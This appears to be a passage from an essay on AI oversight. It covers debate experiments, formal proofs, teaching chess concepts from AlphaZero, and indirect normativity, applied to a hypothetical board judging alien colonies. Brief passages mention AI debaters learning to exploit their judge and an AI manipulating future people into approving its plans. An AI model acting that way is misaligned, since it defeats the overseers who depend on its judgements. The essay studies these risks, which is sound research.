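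Small items may be easy to grade mainly because someone has already worked out the answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that fairly weak AI graders worked well when they had the official answer. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping that answer barely changed how consistently they graded. With no rubric at all, a grader has to work out the answer itself, so its ability matters again. Nobody can supply the official answer for the colonies.

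### Debate with judges who know less

Debate does not need an official answer, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The largest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One claim was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half the participants began with a false belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

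Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of a strong language model, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, a single AI consultant argued for an answer that might be wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

The gain from debate is smaller than it looks. Judges who started at 41 per cent would reach 50 by guessing at random, so about half of the rise could come from debate making them doubt their first answers. The consultancy group started near 50 per cent, so it could not gain in this way. A final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is also far too low for a tree in which many answers must all be right. Carro and colleagues did better by having groups of judges vote after the debate, with more weight for confident members, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3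 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably knew most of the facts already.

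They also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief, then had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. HCH and amplification both use copies of one judge, so those copies may drift towards a shared mistake.

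In a second study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged disputed claims about Covid-19, such as that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half the judges accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with a single adviser it barely changed, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Yet in the 140 sessions where a judge began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3 per cent of the time. This matters for the board because it has so far heard about K from only one AI.

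The judges in both studies mainly lacked facts, and many also held false beliefs. The debaters could fix both problems by giving them information in words they already understood. Researchers had also settled the right answers beforehand, although Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not have experts in each field check them. The Covid claims were controversial, but journal articles could resolve them, unlike a disagreement about what matters morally.

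Debate may also work less well as the debaters become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues' review of the field mentions encouraging results from training, including one study in which debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring. In another, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

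### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case for splitting a question into parts, because software can check every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, claims and proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised another fourteen. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that nobody outside the company had yet verified the claims.

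With a proof in Lean, people don't have to judge the steps that combine the parts, and the tree can be enormous because software checks all of it. Errors don't build up, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a bad step.

People still have to check that the formal claim matches what they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A correct formal version is that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the writer leaves out "greater than *n*", the claim becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't show whether there are infinitely many twin primes. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that the software checks whether a conclusion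 follows from the premises and rules it is given.

Anyone who knows what twin primes are can spot the missing words. In more advanced work, a single term may rest on dozens of earlier definitions, and only specialists can tell whether those definitions are the right ones, because they already have the concepts. Even then, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI described the release as the start of a process, because people would need time to understand the results.

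A formal proof about the colonies would leave the board with its original problem. The AI could define "matters morally" as "has K" and prove in one line that colonies without K don't matter, but the board wanted to know whether that definition is right. A longer proof from more plausible premises would help more, because it would show the board which premises to examine. If one of those premises used K, though, the board would be no better able to judge it than before.

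### The nearest tests of an unfamiliar value question

None of these experiments asked judges a value question posed in concepts the judges lacked. The nearest example involving values is in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI graders that score answers against rubrics. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to save her mother's life. The rubric required answers to state clearly that doctors should not override the refusal. One AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, still gave a rating of 4.99 to an answer arguing that overriding it could be justified.

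The item was explicit, and the grader understood every word. The person who wrote the rubric had already answered the moral question, so the grader only had to notice that two sentences disagreed. The example shows that a grader can fail at a simple part, but it provides little evidence about whether parts can settle a moral question that nobody has answered yet.

Carro and colleagues' experiment has the closest case to a question posed in concepts that people lack. One topic was mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Some participants had probably never heard of it, so they began without a concept that their question used. But a debater could explain the concept in a sentence, and the question was factual, such as whether scientists have raised safety concerns. Similarly, the judges in the 2020 physics debates lacked some of the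 experts' concepts but understood the possible answers.

Researchers could combine the two. They might ask people who have never heard of mirror-image molecules whether the robot surgeon's dog is healthy, show each person only part of the evidence, and compare the result with biochemists' verdict to see whether the non-experts had missed the concept that mattered. The test would still be easier than the board's problem, because biochemists have that concept and everyone agrees that a dog that can't digest its food is not healthy.

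## Teaching the judge new concepts, or deferring to a later judge

When a question depends on a concept that no overseer has, people could try to learn the concept from the AI or leave the question to someone who will understand it better later.

### Chess concepts that people did not have

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's neural network still encodes many of the ideas human players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

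Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and chooses the one it rates highest. At each position along a continuation, a layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen continuation (+) with one that AlphaZero rated lower (−), and searched for a list of weights *v* such that, at every step *t*,

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ.

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The search favours lists in which most weights are zero, but it has to exclude the list of all zeros. Each *v* is a candidate concept that measures something AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. This might be a familiar quality, such as piece activity, or something players have no name for.

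Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** Schut and colleagues showed another AI some positions that illustrated the candidate concept. They kept the concept only if this helped the AI to play similar positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, judging by the network's internal numbers. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

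Of every thousand candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, gives an example in which White has strong pieces near the black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that any such label oversimplifies it.

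Schut and colleagues therefore taught with examples instead of definitions. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The players found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The teaching did not always work, and the paper discusses one concept that a player learned and one that a player did not.

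This is good evidence that people can learn something from a machine that no person could have taught them. But with only four players and a few puzzles each, it can't show how often such teaching works, or whether the players learned particular concepts rather than just coming to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero. They also had a fixed amount of time, so a player who failed to learn a concept might have learned it with longer study.

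### What the filter leaves out

The study provides little evidence about concepts that people can't learn, because its first filter was designed to remove them. The filter rejected 97.6 per cent of candidates, but that is not an estimate of the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are unteachable. Many of the rejected candidates may have been noise, and some may have been concepts that a person could learn but the other AI could not. The search would also have missed any concept that the network stores in a form more complicated than a simple sum with a few weights.

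Much of what a strong chess network represents may be unfamiliar to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its best play. For a concept present in half of all positions, 50 per cent is no better than guessing. This suggests that existing chess vocabulary describes what the deeper layers represent poorly, though people might still be able to learn it.

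Chess is also an unusually easy subject for this kind of teaching. The grandmasters already knew the game extremely well, and they wanted to win. A new concept was useful to them if it led to better moves, which a chess program can check. The ethics board could learn K the same way, by studying pairs of colonies and predicting which would recover from an injury. Its members could measure their progress by how much their predictions improved, without taking the AI's word for it. But better predictions wouldn't show whether K matters morally.

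### Giving a machine's concept a word

Chess players can learn from example positions, but Schut and colleagues expect that other fields may need new language. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested a way to create it in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training changed only the new word's list. Each training example contained a question that ended by asking for an answer described by the new word, followed by an answer with the intended quality, such as being one sentence long, flattering or wrong. There were 2,100 examples for each quality.

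Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma had never seen a definition, but it could often give a useful description. To test a description, they used it in place of the new word and checked whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0 per cent) to that of the training examples (100 per cent).

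| Intended quality | New word | Gemma's description of it | Gemma's best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can pass this test without helping a person understand the word. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of Gemini, a larger model, from 37 sentences to four. Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Similarly, one of Gemma's descriptions of the word for wrong answers mentioned cut-off sentences and missing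 words but not that the answers were incorrect.

The board should therefore test the AI's description of K on its own members. If they can use it to sort colonies they haven't seen, and their sorting predicts which colonies recover, they have learned at least part of the concept. Testing the description on a second AI would not be enough, because both AIs might understand it in a way that people don't.

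People already had words for most of the qualities that Hewitt and colleagues tested, so anyone could tell when a description was wrong. The closest to an unfamiliar concept was a word for answers that a stronger model would consider more probable. Gemma could learn this word in combination with words for short answers and answers that contain numbers, but giving it a few examples in the prompt generally didn't work. Nobody tested whether people could learn to recognise such answers.

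### What a model can put into words

An AI might also use K without being able to describe it. People speak grammatically without being able to state most of the rules they follow, and language models seem to have a similar limitation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to mention. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method estimates how much a pattern of internal activity raises the chance that the model will output that word, now or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts to capture the pattern's general effect rather than its effect in one context.

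When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the method found "halfway" and "done" among the model's internal concepts, although neither word appeared in the request or the reply. They use the term "J-space" for the set of patterns that the method can describe in a few words. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had difficulty with complex reasoning. Most of the model's internal features lie outside the J-space, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the model doesn't use it for most of what it does.

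If K lies outside the J-space, the AI might forecast very well with it but explain it poorly. Even an honest AI might then produce definitions like the ones that have failed to help the board so far. But K's absence from the J-space would not show that humans can't understand it, because the method in its basic form finds only concepts that match a single word (or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, and K has no such word. The method would also miss the neologisms of Hewitt and colleagues, because Gemma could read the new words but not write them.

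When a concept can't be explained in words, the board could still try to learn it from examples, as the grandmasters did. This might take a very long time, since explaining a concept may require far more work than using it to predict.

### What learning K would settle

If the board learned K, splitting might become possible again. Its members would understand the question "Does colony 12 have K?" and could notice when a list of subquestions left out something related to K. Learning K would help most if the board's difficulty was that it didn't understand the instrument readings, or that only the AI could state the rule.

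Teaching would help less if existing human values don't settle whether K matters. The grandmasters didn't need to decide whether winning was good. A board that had mastered K might still have no view on whether it matters, or its view might depend on how its members had learned K. If the AI chose all the examples, it could illustrate K with colonies that shrink from heat, and the absence of K with colonies that look like slime. The members would learn to recognise K correctly, but might also come to care about it for reasons that had nothing to do with K. They could guard against this by having two AIs teach separate groups with different examples and comparing the groups' views.

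### Deferring one day at a time

Alternatively, today's overseer can choose a better judge and leave the question to them. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues sketched a way to do this, which they called indirect normativity, to give a powerful AI a goal when nobody yet knows what would be good in the long run. The sketch assumes that ELK has been solved for plain facts, so the AI will answer truthfully when someone asks what would happen to them under a given plan.

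1. The AI considers many possible plans. For each, it predicts what the overseer's life will be like 24 hours later.
2. The overseer compares these possible future versions of herself and chooses the one whose judgement she would most trust. She doesn't try to work out the long-term consequences. If one version has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably choose the first. She can also choose another person, for example if she is about to die or thinks that someone else is wiser.
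3. The chosen person makes the same kind of choice about who should come next. Because this person exists only in a predicted future, the AI has to predict what they would choose.
4. The process repeats many times. If it goes well, the judges gradually become wiser, until one of them understands the original question.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last judge would most approve of.

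For the colonies, each step might cover one more day for the board. On the first day, the members would judge only whether the next day's board had slept, talked freely and faced no threats. Thousands of days later, a board that had spent years studying K might be able to say whether the colonies matter. The members could get help choosing, for example by hearing two AIs debate which future board deserves more trust.

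This divides the work between judges at different times, but it does not divide the value question. In an HCH tree, each worker answers a small part of the question about the colonies. In the chain, every judge except the last only chooses the next judge. The last judge faces the whole question, including any whole-level distinction, though with a better understanding of it. She might split it into parts, but the chain doesn't require her to.

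The AI could not predict in any detail what people decades from now will think about K, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to. In practice they expect the AI to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and use these once people have worked out what they want.

### What the chain takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues said that they did not intend the sketch to be precise, and that the resulting goal might not even be desirable. They listed four assumptions, besides a solution to ELK:

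- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AI systems to do only the basics, as current morality understands them, until people have decided what they want. Doing these basics is compatible with gaining resources.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people would say.
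- The people in the chain are reasonable and can also reason correctly about their situation.

The first two assumptions concern keeping people safe, so they may not protect the colonies. If the AI finds it can gain influence by mining the seabed under the ice, nothing in today's morality clearly forbids it, because people haven't settled whether the colonies matter. The mining could destroy all forty thousand before anyone was wise enough to object. The board would have to add protection of the colonies to the basics, which means treating them as if they might matter before it knows whether they do.

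### Small errors in a long chain

Each judge can make a mistake in choosing the next. Suppose each choice independently has a one in 10,000 chance of leading the chain permanently astray. After 30 years of daily choices, the chance that the chain is still sound is about a third. A later judge could notice and correct many real mistakes, but a mistake that damages people's judgement also makes them less likely to notice it.

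Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. People decide every day what to read, whom to spend time with and what to believe, and these decisions shape how they will decide later. Humanity's hope of eventually reaching good conclusions already depends on a long chain of such choices. People in the AI's chain could be just as cautious about change, and they could build tools to help them, including other AIs. If future people still can't solve the problem with this help, Christiano and colleagues see little hope of solving it another way.

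The comparison with ordinary life is only partly reassuring, because nobody in ordinary life picks tomorrow's self from thousands of candidates. If the board picks the most impressive of a thousand possible future boards, it may get one that is unusually good at seeming wise. Christiano and colleagues briefly acknowledge a problem of this kind and suggest that a judge who suspects it could delegate to a range of people instead of a single favourite.

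### Plans that look like chance

A more serious difficulty is that a judge may be unable to recognise manipulation. Narrow ELK explains events in terms the judge already understands, and anything else can count as chance. She can use it to learn whether the people on a video are alive or only appear to be, but not whether something she doesn't understand is random noise or part of somebody's plan.

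Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips. A woman watches the advert, and five years later she decides that making paperclips is the best use of her life. Nothing seems wrong to her at any point. If the AI's goal is to do whatever she eventually approves of, it has no reason to warn her about the advert.

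The proposed remedy relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone carefully arranges it. Before watching anything, the woman has no preference between this advert and a thousand others, because she doesn't know how any of them would affect her values. The AI can therefore predict what she would think five years after watching each one. If 999 out of a thousand possible future versions of her think that filling the world with paperclips would be bad, the AI should give little weight to the one who disagrees. The AI averages over futures that look equally good to her now, so it doesn't need to know how the advert works or even that there was any manipulation.

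The AI itself might also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to serve them well. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that manipulating the people in a future would not improve its rating. They admit that the judges might not share the preferences of the people whose future they are judging. Both remedies require the AI to say what people would have thought if events had gone differently, including if a rival had made other choices. Christiano and colleagues think this problem may remain even if ELK is solved.

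### When the average is wrong

Averaging can also give the wrong answer without any manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people need air of a particular composition and pressure to think well. In slightly different air they feel fine but lose their reason over many years, and an outside observer can't see that anything is wrong. The AI considers many possible atmospheres and finds that people go mad in most of them. Ordinary air then looks like the suspicious exception, as the paperclip advert did, and averaging would treat the mad majority's conclusions as the correct result of human reflection.

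They suggest that the AI should favour the average unless a good argument overrides it. One such argument is that a condition closely resembles the ones people are adapted to, which would favour ordinary air. The AI would not need to know why other air causes madness. But the AI could not simply favour whatever would happen by default, because a manipulator might have arranged the default.

The colonies create a similar problem, and this correction may not solve it. Suppose people can understand K only after a particular series of discoveries, which occurs in one possible future out of a thousand. The board in that future concludes that the colonies matter, while the other 999 boards never understand K and conclude that the colonies don't matter. If we averaged their conclusions, the 999 would outweigh the only board that understood the question. Favoring futures that resemble the conditions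 people are adapted to would not help that board either, because learning an alien concept takes people further from those conditions. If the futures were evenly divided, averaging would give no answer.

The AI could give more weight to boards that pass a test of understanding K, such as predicting which colonies will recover. This would distinguish the board that understood K from the 999 that didn't. But it would not show that the board's moral conclusion was sound, because a manipulator could teach people K correctly and still influence what they came to value.

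### When the decision cannot wait

Teaching requires today's overseers to learn a difficult concept and then make the judgement themselves, though they can at least measure how well they have learned it. Delegation is much easier for each judge, who mainly has to recognise good treatment and sound thinking in people very like herself. But she has to trust a long series of later judges, most of whose choices she will never see. The two approaches can be combined, since a later judge will probably understand K only if someone has taught it to her.

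Both approaches need time. Suppose the agency has to decide within a month whether to drill. A month of teaching might give the board a partial grasp of K, which could be worse than none if its members overestimated how well they understood it. A test on new colonies would help them avoid this mistake. If they failed, they would know they couldn't yet answer the question, but they would still have to decide whether to drill.

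Delegation would usually favour postponing the drilling, because a later board can still approve it but can't bring back a colony the drill has destroyed. By waiting, the agency might lose a launch window and a great deal of money. If it had to drill somewhere, it could choose a site with few colonies and leave examples of every known type untouched, both with and without K. This would leave the later board most of its options, but it would destroy some colonies that may matter.

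Waiting doesn't help if inaction is also irreversible. Suppose a warm current will kill all the colonies in one of two valleys, and the agency can divert it from only one. Only the colonies in the first valley have K. The agency might be able to move a few colonies out of the valley it doesn't protect, so later judges could study both kinds, but today's board would still have to choose which valley to save. The AI's prediction of what a far wiser board would say is least reliable on the kind of question today's board can't answer, so the board would have to choose using the values and concepts it already has.
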